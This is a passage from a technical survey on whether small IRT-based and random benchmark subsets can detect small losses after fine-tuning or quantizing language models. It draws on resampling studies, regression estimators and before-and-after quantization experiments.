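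They also choose items differently, dividing the range of abilities into bands and picking the most informative item for each band. They measure this by Fisher information, which in a two-parameter IRT model is $a^2p(1-p)$, where $a$ is the item's discrimination and $p$ is the probability of a right answer. It is largest when the item discriminates sharply and the language model has an even chance of getting it right. A regression then predicts each full score from the results on all six subsets. The root mean squared error, which gives large errors more weight than the average absolute error does, was 1.24 points per benchmark and 0.58 for the average of all six. For MMLU, the average absolute error was 0.97 points.

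Fluid Benchmarking (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, 2025) chooses items for each model during testing instead of using a fixed subset. After each answer, the method re-estimates the model's ability and picks the item with the most Fisher information at that level. Weak models therefore get easier items than strong ones. The final score is an ability estimate on the IRT scale rather than an accuracy. The item parameters came from 102 source models, none of which had been fine-tuned or otherwise trained after pretraining.

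They tested the method on saved checkpoints from the training of six models. With 100 items per benchmark, it predicted a model's rank on a related benchmark slightly better than tinyBenchmarks did, with an average error of 8.7 places against 9.8. Noise improved more, falling from 30.5 to 6.1, measured as how much the result moved up and down from one checkpoint to the next relative to its net gain over training.

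That is encouraging for before-and-after comparisons, since successive checkpoints are closely related models. But an insensitive measure would also produce a smooth curve, so the smoothness does not show that the method would detect a small loss. Also, if the old and new models receive different items, the developer cannot count flips. Giving the new model the items chosen for the old one would solve this, but the selection would then be less adapted to the new model.

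### From one score to a difference

The errors in the estimated scores of two closely related models may cancel, but they can also add up. If a subset overestimates the old model's score by two points and underestimates the new one's by two, the measured change is off by four.

Let $s$ be the typical error of one score and $\rho$ the correlation between the errors for the old and new model. The typical error of the measured change is then

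$$s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

The tinyBenchmarks documentation gives an average absolute error of 1.6 points on MMLU with a standard deviation of 1.5, so $s$ is about 2.2 points. The table shows how this value of $s$ affects the non-inferiority test with a two-point margin, assuming normally distributed errors.

| Correlation of errors | Typical error of the measured change (points) | Chance that an equally accurate new model passes |
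|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 23% |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 42% |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 65% |
| 0.95 | 0.7 | 89% |

For 80 percent power, the correlation between the old and new models' errors has to be about 0.93. It could be that high after a mild change, because the two models give the same answers to most items. If the change altered no answers at all, the two errors would be identical. But errors reported one model at a time do not show this correlation.

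Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) come closest to measuring it in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in the random numbers used to initialize them. On the full HellaSwag benchmark, a test of common-sense reasoning with 10,042 items, the ten models' scores had a standard deviation of 0.21 points. On the 100-item version, scored with gp-IRT, it was 2.42. If the subset had misjudged all ten models by the same amount, the spread would have stayed near 0.21. The typical difference between two such models grows from 0.3 to 3.4 points, and almost all of the larger difference is spurious. The spread also grew on the other two benchmarks, from 0.80 to 1.86 points on ARC-Challenge (science questions) and from 0.41 to 1.49 on GSM8K. The anchor score alone was slightly less noisy than gp-IRT on all three.

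These results show that errors on closely matched models can be largely independent, but they probably overstate the problem for quantization. A quantized model is an approximate copy of the original, whereas models trained from different starting points share no weights. Madaan and colleagues also compared 70 models in pairs, and in the worst case the small subsets reversed the result for 12 percent of the pairs. They accept the method for estimating a model's score but caution against using it to compare models.

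### What one flipped anchor does

Because $\lambda$ depends only on the source models and the number of anchors, it is the same for the old and new model. The estimated change is therefore the same blend of two changes:

$$\Delta\hat G=\lambda\,\Delta\hat A+(1-\lambda)\,\Delta\hat P$$

In the earlier example with $\lambda=0.44$, if the answer to one anchor with a weight of 2 percent changes from right to wrong, the anchor score falls by two points. The p-IRT estimate also falls, because the new model's estimated ability drops. In a simple IRT model where all items discriminate equally, the fitted ability always makes the predicted number of right answers on the subset equal the actual number, so one fewer right answer out of 100 lowers the predictions by about one point. The blended score drops by about 1.4 points, from 67.8 to 66.3.

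One wrong answer on MMLU's 14,000 items lowers the full score by 0.007 points. If the item is an anchor representing 280 items, the anchor score falls by two points, which is accurate only if all 280 went from right to wrong. The evidence that these items change together comes from the source models, which differ widely in ability. Flips after a mild change have a different cause. They occur mainly on items where the model's top two answers were nearly tied, as Dutta and colleagues found for compression. Items in the same cluster may be equally likely to flip without flipping together.

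If the flips within a cluster are independent, the anchor is no better for measuring a change than an item drawn at random from the cluster. At 10 percent discordance, 100 equally weighted anchors would then give a standard error of 3.2 points for the change in the anchor score, the same as a random subset. Unequal weights would increase the standard error, to about 3.5 points if half the anchors had a weight of 1.5 percent and half 0.5 percent. Clustering would then help estimate a single score, where the broad pattern of easy and hard items matters most, but would help much less with a small change. This is an inference from how flips arise. Madaan and colleagues report results consistent with it, but did not test how flips cluster.

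### A chosen subset has no sampling error of its own

A standard error describes how much a result would vary across repeated random draws of items, but the released MMLU subset always contains the same 100 items. For a given old and new model, its error is therefore fixed, and rerunning the subset averages out only the noise between runs. Developers can still apply the paired formula or a bootstrap to the anchors, but both treat the items as a random sample. That may be a fair approximation if the selection is unrelated to which items flip, though the selection method doesn't guarantee this.

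*Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (2026) shows that results can depend on which subset is used. It compares three models on two datasets, using five fixed subsets of each size. Even at the smallest size, the average over the five subsets stayed close to the full-benchmark result. But in all 18 comparisons, results varied more between subsets of the smallest size than between subsets half the size of the benchmark. A developer who runs only one small subset gets one of these varying results and can't calculate the average.

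A better way to estimate a chosen subset's error is to calibrate it on known cases. A developer could measure many model changes on both the subset and the full benchmark, and record how far apart the two estimates of each change were. metabench (Kipnis and colleagues) does this for single scores, building its confidence intervals from the errors on test models with similar predicted scores. An interval for a change would require calibrating on pairs of models, and it would be valid only for changes like those in the calibration set.

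Reusing the same items creates another bias. A developer who tries twenty fine-tuning settings and keeps the one that scores best on 100 items is partly selecting for luck on those items. Kipnis and colleagues supply a second version of metabench with entirely different items, which the developer can use to check the chosen setting.

### Losses confined to one skill

Some changes damage one skill and leave the rest alone. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) reports that the commercial model Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, under strict scoring. The drop was only 0.04 points when the same responses were scored more leniently, so nearly all the loss was in exact compliance with the instructions.

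An IRT estimate can shrink a loss like this, especially when it pools evidence across benchmarks. Polo and colleagues recommend estimating a model's abilities from all six benchmarks together, because 600 answers provide more information about ability than 100. Suppose a changed model loses two correct answers among the 100 anchor items on one benchmark and none on the other five. In a one-ability IRT model where all items discriminate equally, losing two of 600 answers lowers the predicted score by about a third of a point on every benchmark. With equally weighted anchors and $\lambda=0.44$, the gp-IRT score then falls by about 1.1 points on the damaged benchmark, instead of two, and slightly on each of the others.

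An IRT model with several abilities could do better if one of them matched the damaged skill. Fitting can find such an ability only if the source models differ in that skill independently of the others, and most leaderboard models are good or bad at many things at once. Kipnis and colleagues found that a single factor explained 79 percent of the variation in ability across the six benchmarks. Results on one benchmark therefore help predict results on another, but the effects of a model change may not follow the same pattern.

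The amount of smoothing depends on the version. The released tinyBenchmarks subsets do not support pooling, because Polo and colleagues generated the MMLU subset separately. In metabench, pooling is part of the method. Even without pooling, a loss in one MMLU subject is hard to detect. Each of the 57 subjects contributes at most 1.8 points to the score, and with 100 anchors there are fewer than two per subject on average. If no anchor tests the damaged material, the loss will not change the anchor score or the predictions.

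The predictions are also much less accurate for individual answers than for averages. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang et al., 2025) reports that conventional IRT models correctly predicted about 72 percent of individual results on held-out data, and its own neural-network version about 80 percent. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) tested a Rasch model on 183 models and more than 78,000 questions. Given one right and one wrong answer from the held-out data, the Rasch model assigned the right one the higher probability 83 percent of the time on average. Such predictions are accurate enough to estimate an overall score, because individual mistakes largely cancel. But with 20 to 28 percent of the predictions wrong, mistakes are more common than the flips that a typical compression causes. It is still an inference that smoothing makes a real before-and-after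 comparison less accurate, because these studies measured how well IRT predicts one model's answers, not changes in them.

### When items stop behaving as calibrated

All these estimates use item parameters from one group of models to score another. Psychometricians call the condition that makes this legitimate measurement invariance. It means that two test takers with the same ability have the same probability of answering a given item correctly, whichever group they belong to:

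$$P(Y_i=1\mid\theta,\text{group})=P(Y_i=1\mid\theta)$$

An item shows differential item functioning when one group finds it harder than another group of equal ability does. For example, a math problem about baseball might be harder for students who have never seen a game. Item parameter drift is the same problem over time, as when an exam question leaks and becomes easier for later test takers.

Fine-tuning can turn the old and new model into two such groups. Training on material close to certain items makes those items easier without raising general ability, much as a leak does, and forgetting a subject makes its items harder. Training can also change the format of answers. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) traces what happened to 7,539 test results when fine-tuned coding models replaced their originals. Of the results that went from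 right to wrong, 47.2 percent were format or parsing errors, often because the model wrapped its code in markup that the scoring program could not read. Such markup can make a model fail easy items as readily as hard ones, which would produce the pattern that Polo and colleagues warned about.

In the one direct measurement of fine-tuning breaking invariance, which is an extreme case, Kipnis and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on one version of metabench and tested them on both. Scores rose by 5.8 to 8.1 points on the trained version and by 0.4 to 3.3 points on the version with different items. An IRT model with fixed parameters would have treated most of the first gain as an increase in ability. In a real project, a similar gain on a few familiar items could offset a loss elsewhere and leave the estimated score unchanged.

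Madaan and colleagues estimated how well each item separated good models from bad, first among weaker models and then among the 14 strongest of their 70. On GSM8K, the correlation between the two sets of estimates was −0.30, so items that separated the weaker models well tended to separate the strongest ones less well. When they split the models at random instead, the correlation was 0.58, which suggests that the difference in strength caused the disagreement. Item parameters estimated on older models may therefore not hold for much stronger new ones.

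*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) fits separate IRT models to translated versions of the same benchmarks, using about 100 language models. On the math benchmark, agreement between languages was 0.54 for difficulty and only 0.19 for discrimination, where 1 means that every language ranks the items identically. The instability of discrimination matters for tinyBenchmarks, whose clusters depend on a multidimensional form of it. However, translation changes the items rather than the models, and is probably a bigger disturbance than most fine-tuning.

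In the test on 40 specialized models, however, errors with IRT anchors rose only slightly. Many leaderboard models are fine-tuned, so the source models already include a good deal of the variety that fine-tuning creates. Ordinary fine-tuning may therefore cause too little drift to matter for a score that only has to be right within two points, but a no-degradation claim requires more precision. None of these studies measured drift after quantization or safety training, so its effect on a before-and-after difference in those cases remains an inference.

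### Putting uncertainty on IRT scores

Most IRT-based benchmarks, including tinyBenchmarks, treat the fitted item parameters as exact. Two papers from 2026 attach uncertainty to them. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) takes the neural-network IRT model of Zhou and colleagues and puts a normal distribution around the weights of its final layer, which gives a range of plausible abilities for each evaluated model. Among 12 models on a leaderboard, only 2 of the 66 pairs could be distinguished with 95 percent confidence.

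That number is doubtful, probably because the ability ranges are too wide. The data covered 29,309 items, so item-sampling error on a single accuracy would be about 0.3 points, and the 12 models ranged from small 2023 systems to DeepSeek-V3. Most of those pairs should be easy to tell apart. Mandujano Reyes checked that the method's predicted probabilities matched held-out answers, which does not test whether the ability ranges have the right width.

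Takayama and Shimizu (2026) derive standard errors for both abilities and item parameters in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*. They point out that the precision of the item parameters depends mainly on the number of distinct source models. Querying the same model many times does not help, and closely related models add less than the same number of unrelated models would, because the method assumes that the models are independent. The method can also use the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, which carries more information than whether the model answered correctly.

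To claim no degradation, a developer needs the standard error of the difference between the two models' abilities. As in any paired comparison, this should be smaller than the two separate standard errors imply. Takayama and Shimizu's calculation produces covariances between abilities as well as standard errors, so in principle it could supply this figure. They state that the calculation also assumes measurement invariance. When they combined MMLU results from the Open LLM Leaderboard and HELM, which test models under different procedures, they found systematic shifts in ability between the two. A developer can avoid that problem by testing the old and new models in the same way. But if fine-tuning has changed how some items behave, the estimated difference will still be biased, and a standard error that assumes invariance will not include the bias.

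## Resampling studies: which differences subsets preserve

Whether a subset's errors in estimating two models' scores cancel is partly an empirical question. Researchers can study it without rerunning any models, by using stored leaderboard results to calculate how hundreds of models would have scored on any subset.

The studies share a basic design. Researchers divide the stored models into source models and test models, as Polo and colleagues did, and use only the subset results for the test models. From these they estimate each test model's full score, or rank the test models, and compare the answer with the stored full results. They repeat this with many divisions so that the outcome does not depend on a single one.

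### How far apart two models must be

Yauney and colleagues used this design to find out how often a subset puts two models in the right order. They sorted pairs of test models by how far apart they were on the full benchmark, in bins half a point wide. Let $\Delta_{\text{full}}$ be the better model's lead on the full benchmark and $\Delta_{\text{sub}}$ its lead on the subset. The agreement for a bin $B$ is

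$$\text{agreement}(B)=P(\Delta_{\text{sub}}>0\mid\Delta_{\text{full}}\in B)$$

Agreement climbs toward 100 percent as the full-benchmark difference between the models grows. The minimum detectable ability difference (MDAD) is the smallest difference at which agreement reaches 80 percent, a threshold Yauney and colleagues borrowed from the convention for statistical power. Using thresholds of 70, 90 or 95 percent changed the MDADs but left the comparison between methods much the same.

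They ran 50 trials on each of four benchmarks: MMLU, MMLU-Pro, BIG-bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks) and GPQA (448 graduate-level science questions). Each trial used 300 source models and 50 test models, and held out half of the items to check whether the results carried over to new questions. Two of the six selection methods were random, one drawing from the whole benchmark and the other equally from each subject. The other four used the source models: tinyBenchmarks, Anchor Points, a method that samples from groups of items with similar model confidence, and one that spreads its choices as widely as possible. They tested tinyBenchmarks' anchor items without its IRT predictions, because the predictions had made little difference in early experiments.

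With ten MMLU items, the MDAD was 12.5 points for tinyBenchmarks and 20 for uniform random sampling. On BIG-bench Hard, the MDAD for tinyBenchmarks was 16 points with 10 items, 4 with 100, and 1 with 1,000. With 100 MMLU-Pro items, it was 3.7 points for tinyBenchmarks and 4.4 for random sampling. Random sampling became competitive at around 250 items (200 on GPQA), where every method had an MDAD of two points or less.

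Differences of four points are common on a leaderboard but large for two versions of one model. Yauney and colleagues also looked at a more closely matched group of 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters each, most of which scored between 27 and 40 percent on MMLU-Pro. With 25 items, every method had an MDAD of at least five points, and 51 percent of the pairs differed by five points or less. With 1,000 items, most methods had an MDAD of two points, which still left 21 percent of the pairs too close to rank reliably. On average, a subset ranks such a pair correctly less than 80 percent of the time.

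The definition of agreement counts a tie on the subset as a failure. Ties are common on tiny subsets. For example, two equally accurate models that disagree on 30 percent of items will tie on ten random items about 23 percent of the time. Ties probably explain some of random sampling's poor results at ten items, because methods that weight their items unequally rarely produce exact ties. Counting ties as failures is right for a no-degradation claim, since a tie would lead a developer to overlook a real loss.

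### Where chosen items did well

Anchor Points, an earlier method by Vivek and colleagues, was clearly the best at very small sizes. It groups items on which the source models' confidence in the right answer rises and falls together, then keeps the most central item of each group. In the version Yauney and colleagues tested, a model's score is a weighted average of the probabilities it gives to the right answers. With ten items from BIG-bench Hard, the MDAD was 6 points, compared with about 15 for the other methods. Ten items from MMLU-Pro were enough to rank models more than four points apart.

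Some of this advantage may come from using probabilities, which can differ between two models even when both answer correctly. A developer could also use the model's probabilities in a before-and-after test, if they are available.

Anchor Points improved less as the subset grew, and at 1,000 items it had the highest MDADs of all the methods. Yauney and colleagues suspect this is because its clusters become very uneven at that size. On MMLU-Pro, 47 percent of the 1,000 clusters held a single item, while the largest tenth held half of the benchmark, so a few anchor items had to represent a great many others.

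With 100 items from MMLU-Pro, Anchor Points estimated individual scores less accurately than random sampling did, but ranked pairs of models more reliably. This is direct evidence that errors can cancel in a comparison, because Anchor Points must have misjudged many models in the same direction. A method's average error on single models can therefore make it look either worse or better at comparing models than it is.

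The chosen subsets also predicted rankings on new questions. When Yauney and colleagues tested them on the held-out half of each benchmark, the MDAD rose by no more than about half a point on the three larger benchmarks. The increase was bigger when they chose items separately within each subject of MMLU-Pro, averaging 0.4 points for Anchor Points, 1.1 for tinyBenchmarks and 1.2 for random sampling. Random sampling can't overfit to the items it draws from, so most of that increase probably occurs because two halves of a subject don't rank models identically. This is good evidence that chosen subsets work on new questions of the same kind, at least for ranking leaderboard models.

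### Predicting the full score by regression

Averaging the answers on a subset is only one way to estimate a model's full score. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares 11 estimation methods on 19 benchmarks. In the main test, each method could use 50 items, and a random three-quarters of the models served as source models.

The plain average of 50 random items missed the full score by 4.8 points on average. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt then used the same random items but replaced the average with ridge regression. This method learns from the source models how to predict the full score from answers to those items, and it keeps the weights small to avoid fitting noise. The error fell to 2.9 points, and the average reduction across benchmarks was 37 percent. The gp-IRT estimator, which uses selected anchor items instead of random ones,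 had an error of 3.3 points. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt conclude that the choice of items matters little and that most of the gain comes from learning to predict the full score.

Their averages don't quite support their further claim that plain random sampling beats every other method if it gets twice as many items. Random sampling with 100 items had an error of 3.3 points, which is worse than regression with 50. With 200 items, it tied regression with 100, at 2.1 points. Doubling a random subset is still a good alternative for anyone without a large collection of stored results, and it avoids the assumptions of the regression.

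Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, agree about regression but find that the choice of items matters too. They pick items one at a time using minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR), which favors items that are highly informative about the source models' full scores and share little information with the items already chosen. They then use kernel ridge regression, which can learn from pairs of answers as well as single ones. For example, getting two particular items right may raise a model's predicted score by more than the two answers would separately.

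They tested this on seven leaderboard benchmarks, using 30 source models and a tenth of each benchmark's items. The root mean squared error was 1.9 points, compared with 3.5 for simply averaging scores on a random subset. They also tried a demanding alternative that draws 10,000 random subsets and keeps the one whose regression predicts best. Its error was 2.3 points with the same kernel regression.

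### How much the choice of items matters

On these figures, the disagreement looks smaller than the two conclusions suggest. Replacing a random subset's average with regression on the best of 10,000 random subsets reduces error by 1.2 points, and selecting items with mRMR instead reduces it by another 0.4. Most of the gain comes from regression, as Zhang, Dorner and Hardt argue, but choosing better items also helps. The subsets also differ greatly in size, with about 1,200 items in a tenth of MMLU-Pro compared with 50.

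Several other studies from 2026 found little or no benefit from careful selection. *MINCE* (2026) first sets the subset size, increasing it until another step would reduce the worst-case error by less than a point. This gave 1,500 items for MMLU and 400 for GSM8K. The paper finds that random sampling at those sizes already has so little variance that sampling by category can reduce it only slightly. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) discards items whose text closely resembles other items' text. The resulting subsets reproduced model rankings no better on average than random subsets of the same size, although they covered the benchmark's categories more evenly than at least 92 percent of those random subsets.

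The number of source models matters as well. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) had results from only 18 audio models, 12 of which served as source models in each test. Regression on random items tracked the full scores less well than a plain average of random items, and an IRT-based method did about as well as the average. Random sampling also did better than selecting items by embeddings (numerical summaries of their content) based on a single type of data. Combined embeddings worked well, and scores on only 50 items chosen with them had a correlation of 0.934 with the full scores.

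*Learning More from Less* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used only ten source models on five benchmarks. With 100 items, the average error was 3.3 points for random sampling, 2.7 for gp-IRT and 11.1 for Anchor Points. This reverses the earlier result for Anchor Points, but this version grouped items by whether ten models got them right, which is far less information than the confidence of 300 models. It still ranked models slightly better than random sampling did with ten items from GSM8K or BIG-bench Hard, and worse with 50, much as Yauney and colleagues found. The paper also proposes RepCore, which groups items by the source models' internal activations. RepCore ranked models best on average, but with 200 items its rank correlation with the full benchmark was 0.975, against 0.972 for random sampling.

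Chosen items therefore seem most useful when the subset is limited to a few dozen items and there are many similar source models to learn from. A no-degradation claim with a margin of one or two points needs a much larger subset. At that size, random sampling is nearly as accurate as choosing items, and its sampling error is easy to calculate.

### When the model is stronger than the source models

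All these methods learn from existing models, but developers often want to test a better one. To imitate this, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt used the weakest half of the models as source models and the top 30 percent as test models. With 50 items, the error of regression on random items rose from 2.9 points to 13.6, while the error of the plain random average stayed at about 4.6. With 200 items, regression was still off by 11.1 points and the random average by only 2.0. The gp-IRT estimator was much more accurate than regression, but slightly less accurate than the random average at every subset size.

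Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao repeated the test with their own methods and published rank correlations as well as errors. The table converts the correlations into the share of model pairs each method put in the wrong order. "Similar" means the source and test models covered the same range of ability. "Stronger" means the source models came from the bottom half and the test models from the top 30 percent.

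| Method | Error, similar models (points) | Error, stronger models (points) | Pairs misranked, similar | Pairs misranked, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR items with kernel regression | 1.9 | 11.4 | 8% | 24% |
| gp-IRT | 2.4 | 4.3 | 10% | 13% |
| Anchor Points | 4.9 | 11.7 | 13% | 16% |
| AIPW | 3.0 | 3.6 | 12% | 12% |
| Random average | 3.5 | 3.8 | 12% | 12% |

The ranking columns matter most for comparing two models. Regression misranked three times as many pairs as before, and twice as many as random sampling did. Underestimating every strong model by the same 11 points would have preserved their order, so the errors must have differed between models. Much of the 11 points is probably a shared bias, but a developer can't count on such errors to cancel.

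The drop in accuracy came from the gap in ability between the source models and the tested models, not from the tested models being unfamiliar. When Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao left out a whole family of models, such as Qwen or Llama, and then tested on it, their method's error hardly changed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues chose source models from the 30 oldest and tested on newer ones. With 30 items, gp-IRT still had a smaller error than random sampling (4.9 points against 6.0), although it ranked the models slightly worse. Compression seldom makes a model much stronger, so this problem mainly affects developers whose original model is already better than the source models.

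Regression can also distort differences between models inside the familiar range. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao found that their method overestimated the weakest models and underestimated the strongest, a common effect of regression toward the mean. This makes differences near both ends look smaller than they are. If the predicted score near the top rises by only 0.7 points for each point of true accuracy, a real loss of two points will look like 1.4. Bowyer and colleagues did not measure this effect on changed models, but anyone using regression to rule out a small loss would need to correct for it.

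### A correction that keeps the estimate honest

AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) was the exception in both studies. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt adapted it from a statistical technique for missing data. It uses a random subset of $n$ items from a benchmark of $N$. A regression learns to predict the test model's answer to an item from the source models' answers to the same item, and then predicts every answer, including those already known. The known answers show whether the predictions are generally too high or too low, and the estimate corrects for this:

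$$\hat A=\bar Y_{\text{tested}}+\frac{N-n}{N}\left(\bar y_{\text{untested}}-\bar y_{\text{tested}}\right)$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the average of the model's actual results and $\bar y$ is the average of the predictions. Predictions that are five points too high everywhere don't change the estimate, because the extra five points cancel in the brackets. Bad predictions therefore make AIPW less precise without biasing it much. With 50 items and stronger test models, AIPW beat the random average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but only by 13 percent on average. With 200 items, its advantage shrank to 2 percent.

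AIPW has a simple connection to the paired comparison. Suppose the developer has already run the old model on the full benchmark and uses it as the only source model, and suppose the regression predicts that the new model will answer every item as the old one did. Substituting the old model's answers for the predictions gives

$$\hat A=\text{old model's full score}+\hat\Delta$$

where $\hat\Delta$ is the net difference on the subset. The estimated change is then just the paired difference, and its error depends on the discordance rate and the number of items in the usual way. Other source models could reduce that error only by helping to predict which items will flip, and in which direction. A collection of unrelated models may well identify items of middling difficulty, where flips are more likely, but it probably contains little information about whether a particular flip will be harmful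 or beneficial. Most of what elaborate prediction can offer a before-and-after test is therefore already available from pairing.

### Why ranking two models is easier than bounding a loss

If a subset has an MDAD of two points and a model change causes a loss of exactly two points, the new model will still tie or outscore the old one on that subset about one time in five. This is much weaker than the guarantee a developer wants.

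Under the normal approximation, a random subset ranks two models correctly 80 percent of the time when their true difference is about 0.84 standard errors. A non-inferiority test with 80 percent power needs a margin of about 2.49 standard errors, which is nearly three times as wide, so it takes nearly nine times as many items for a difference of the same size. At 10 percent discordance, about 177 random items are enough to rank models two points apart correctly 80 percent of the time, but ruling out a two-point loss takes the 1,546 calculated earlier. The finding that random sampling does well from about 250 items is useful advice for ranking, but it does not provide a sample size for a no-degradation claim.

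MDAD also doesn't cover the case the developer hopes for, in which the two models are equally accurate. There is then no correct order to recover, so the agreement curve cannot show how often a harmless change would look harmful. It also doesn't show how large the measured difference is likely to be. A developer needs both pieces of information to decide whether to release a quantized model.

In one respect, these studies probably understate how well subsets detect the effects of a model change. Most of their pairs are unrelated models, which disagree on many items. The MDADs for random subsets of 50 and 100 MMLU-Pro items are consistent with disagreement on roughly 20 to 30 percent of items. If the old and new model disagreed on only 10 percent, the MDAD for 100 random items would fall from 4.4 points to about 3. Chosen subsets should also benefit when both models make the same errors, but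 they could lose their advantage over random ones, since the answers that change between right and wrong need not follow the patterns used to choose the items. Settling this requires running models before and after an actual change.

The studies are too optimistic in another respect, because leaderboard models seldom differ in just one subject. Yauney and colleagues tested BenTo, which keeps entire subjects and drops the rest. Its MMLU subset has 801 items from only three subjects, yet its MDAD was 1.5 points, the same as for 801 items drawn at random from the whole benchmark. Its average error on individual scores was also almost identical (1.34 points, against 1.30 for the random items).

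Three subjects were evidently as good as the full set for ranking leaderboard models. But if fine-tuning damaged only a model's knowledge of a subject outside those three, the BenTo score would not change, while a random subset of the same size would contain some of the affected items. Both subsets have the same MDAD because leaderboard models rarely differ in this way.

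## Experiments that compress or rerun a model

To find out whether a subset would catch real damage, researchers have to change a model and test it before and after. Quantization suits this well because it rounds a model's weights, and sometimes the numbers it computes while running, from 16 bits to 8 or 4 without training it further. The two versions should therefore differ only by the rounding, and a researcher can make many versions from the same original.

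Kübler and colleagues tested 13 compressed versions of four models. For three of the models, they used six benchmarks with 25,282 items in total, enough to measure losses well below one point. They also reran an unchanged model several times, which shows how much scores can differ without compression.

### Reruns of an unchanged model

When they ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model twice with the same command, 331 items flipped, 163 of them from right to wrong. Of the 331, 328 were in MATH, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, and three were in IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. No results changed on the other four benchmarks, which have 19,741 items in total. The discordance rate of 1.3 percent is therefore an average of 6.6 percent on MATH and almost zero elsewhere. MATH probably had more flips because the model has to write out a solution, and one different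 word early on can change everything that follows.

Running the model on one GPU instead of eight, or on an older type of GPU, also flipped 1.3 to 1.5 percent of the items in MMLU-Pro, where the plain rerun had flipped none. The flips nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy changed by at most 0.14 points. But on MUSR, a reasoning benchmark with only 756 items, the older GPU raised the score by half a point.

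On a small subset, this noise can be larger than the loss a developer is trying to detect. With 6.6 percent discordance, two runs of the same model on 100 random MATH items would give different scores about five times in six, and the standard deviation of the difference would be 2.6 points. A two-point drop on such a subset after quantizing a model would therefore be weak evidence that quantization had made the model worse.

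These runs always took the model's most likely next word. In ordinary use, most openly released models choose words partly at random, which adds more variation. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) puts this variation at about 1 percent of the score between runs of unquantized models. Kübler and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yuan and others in which harmless changes shifted the accuracy of reasoning models by as much as 9 percent.

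A developer can reduce this noise by running each item several times. Kübler and colleagues ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b 24 times on every question in GPQA and in a set of 30 competition problems. A complete rerun still moved the average by about half a point, and the score on the competition problems by a full point. Extra runs also don't reduce item-sampling error. Kübler and colleagues warn against counting repeated answers as separate items, because a developer could then make any small difference look significant by rerunning the same questions.

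### The same number of flips with different losses

Several of the compressed versions use FP8, an 8-bit number format. Some store the model's weights in FP8, and others store only the cache in FP8, which holds intermediate results for text the model has already processed. The table compares three of these FP8 versions with the plain rerun and two other compressed versions. The p-values come from the one-sided McNemar test with all benchmarks pooled.

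| Version | Harmful flips | Beneficial flips | Discordance rate | Net difference (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, unchanged rerun | 163 | 168 | 1.3% | +0.02 | 0.63 |
| 8B, FP8 weights | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8B, FP8 cache | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | −0.79 | 0.00002 |
| 8B, 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | 12.6% | −1.73 | below 0.00001 |
| 70B, 8-bit integers | 485 | 362 | 4.2% | −0.61 | 0.00001 |
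| 70B, FP8 cache | 453 | 395 | 4.2% | −0.29 | 0.025 |

The FP8 weights and the FP8 cache flipped almost the same number of items on the 8B model, but only the cache made the model measurably worse. Kübler and colleagues tested only for losses, but their counts are also large enough to support a claim of no loss. For the FP8 weights, the one-sided 95 percent limit on the loss is about 0.3 points, so they would pass a non-inferiority test with a half-point margin on this mix of benchmarks. The FP8 cache's loss is unlikely to exceed 1.1 points, so it would fail that test but pass one with a two-point margin.

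With the cache, the model answered a net 199 fewer items correctly, 101 of them on MATH and 86 on MMLU-Pro. On GPQA, 25 items went from right to wrong and 25 from wrong to right, so a developer who ran only the 1,192 GPQA items would have reported identical scores.

The evidence on the 70B model is weaker. Kübler and colleagues ran three tests that combine the benchmarks in different ways, and called a version degraded if any test gave a p-value below 0.05. Two tests fell below that threshold for the FP8 cache, and the third gave 0.076. With 13 compressed versions tested, a p-value of 0.025 could easily occur by chance. The loss may well be real, since the same change clearly hurt the smaller model, but this result alone doesn't establish it.

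### What 100 random items would have shown

Suppose the developer had drawn 100 items at random from the same pool instead of running all of it, and suppose the measured flip rates are the true ones. The possible outcomes for the two FP8 caches follow from those rates:

| Result on 100 random items | 8B, loss of 0.79 points | 70B, loss of 0.29 points |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of flips | 9.0 | 4.2 |
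| New model scores lower | 54% | 45% |
| Scores are equal | 13% | 20% |
| New model scores higher | 33% | 35% |
| Exact McNemar test finds a loss | 4% | 1% |

The 8B developer would have seen an equal or better score 46 percent of the time, and the 70B developer 55 percent. A drop would also have been weak evidence of degradation, because a harmless change with the same discordance rate as the 8B cache would lower the score on 43 percent of such subsets.

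The developer would need about 9,000 items for the 8B model and 32,000 for the 70B model to detect these losses with 80 percent power. Kübler and colleagues had only 20,282 items for the 70B model, so an experiment of that size would miss a true loss of 0.29 points more than a third of the time.

In the same experiments, the 70B model with 4-bit weights scored 17.7 percent, down from 57.2. A random subset of 100 items would almost certainly have shown a drop of more than 25 points. When Kübler and colleagues spot-checked the compressed model in different software, the drop was much smaller, so most of the original drop came from something other than quantization, apparently a bug in the program they had been using to run the model.

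### A smaller test set of unstable items

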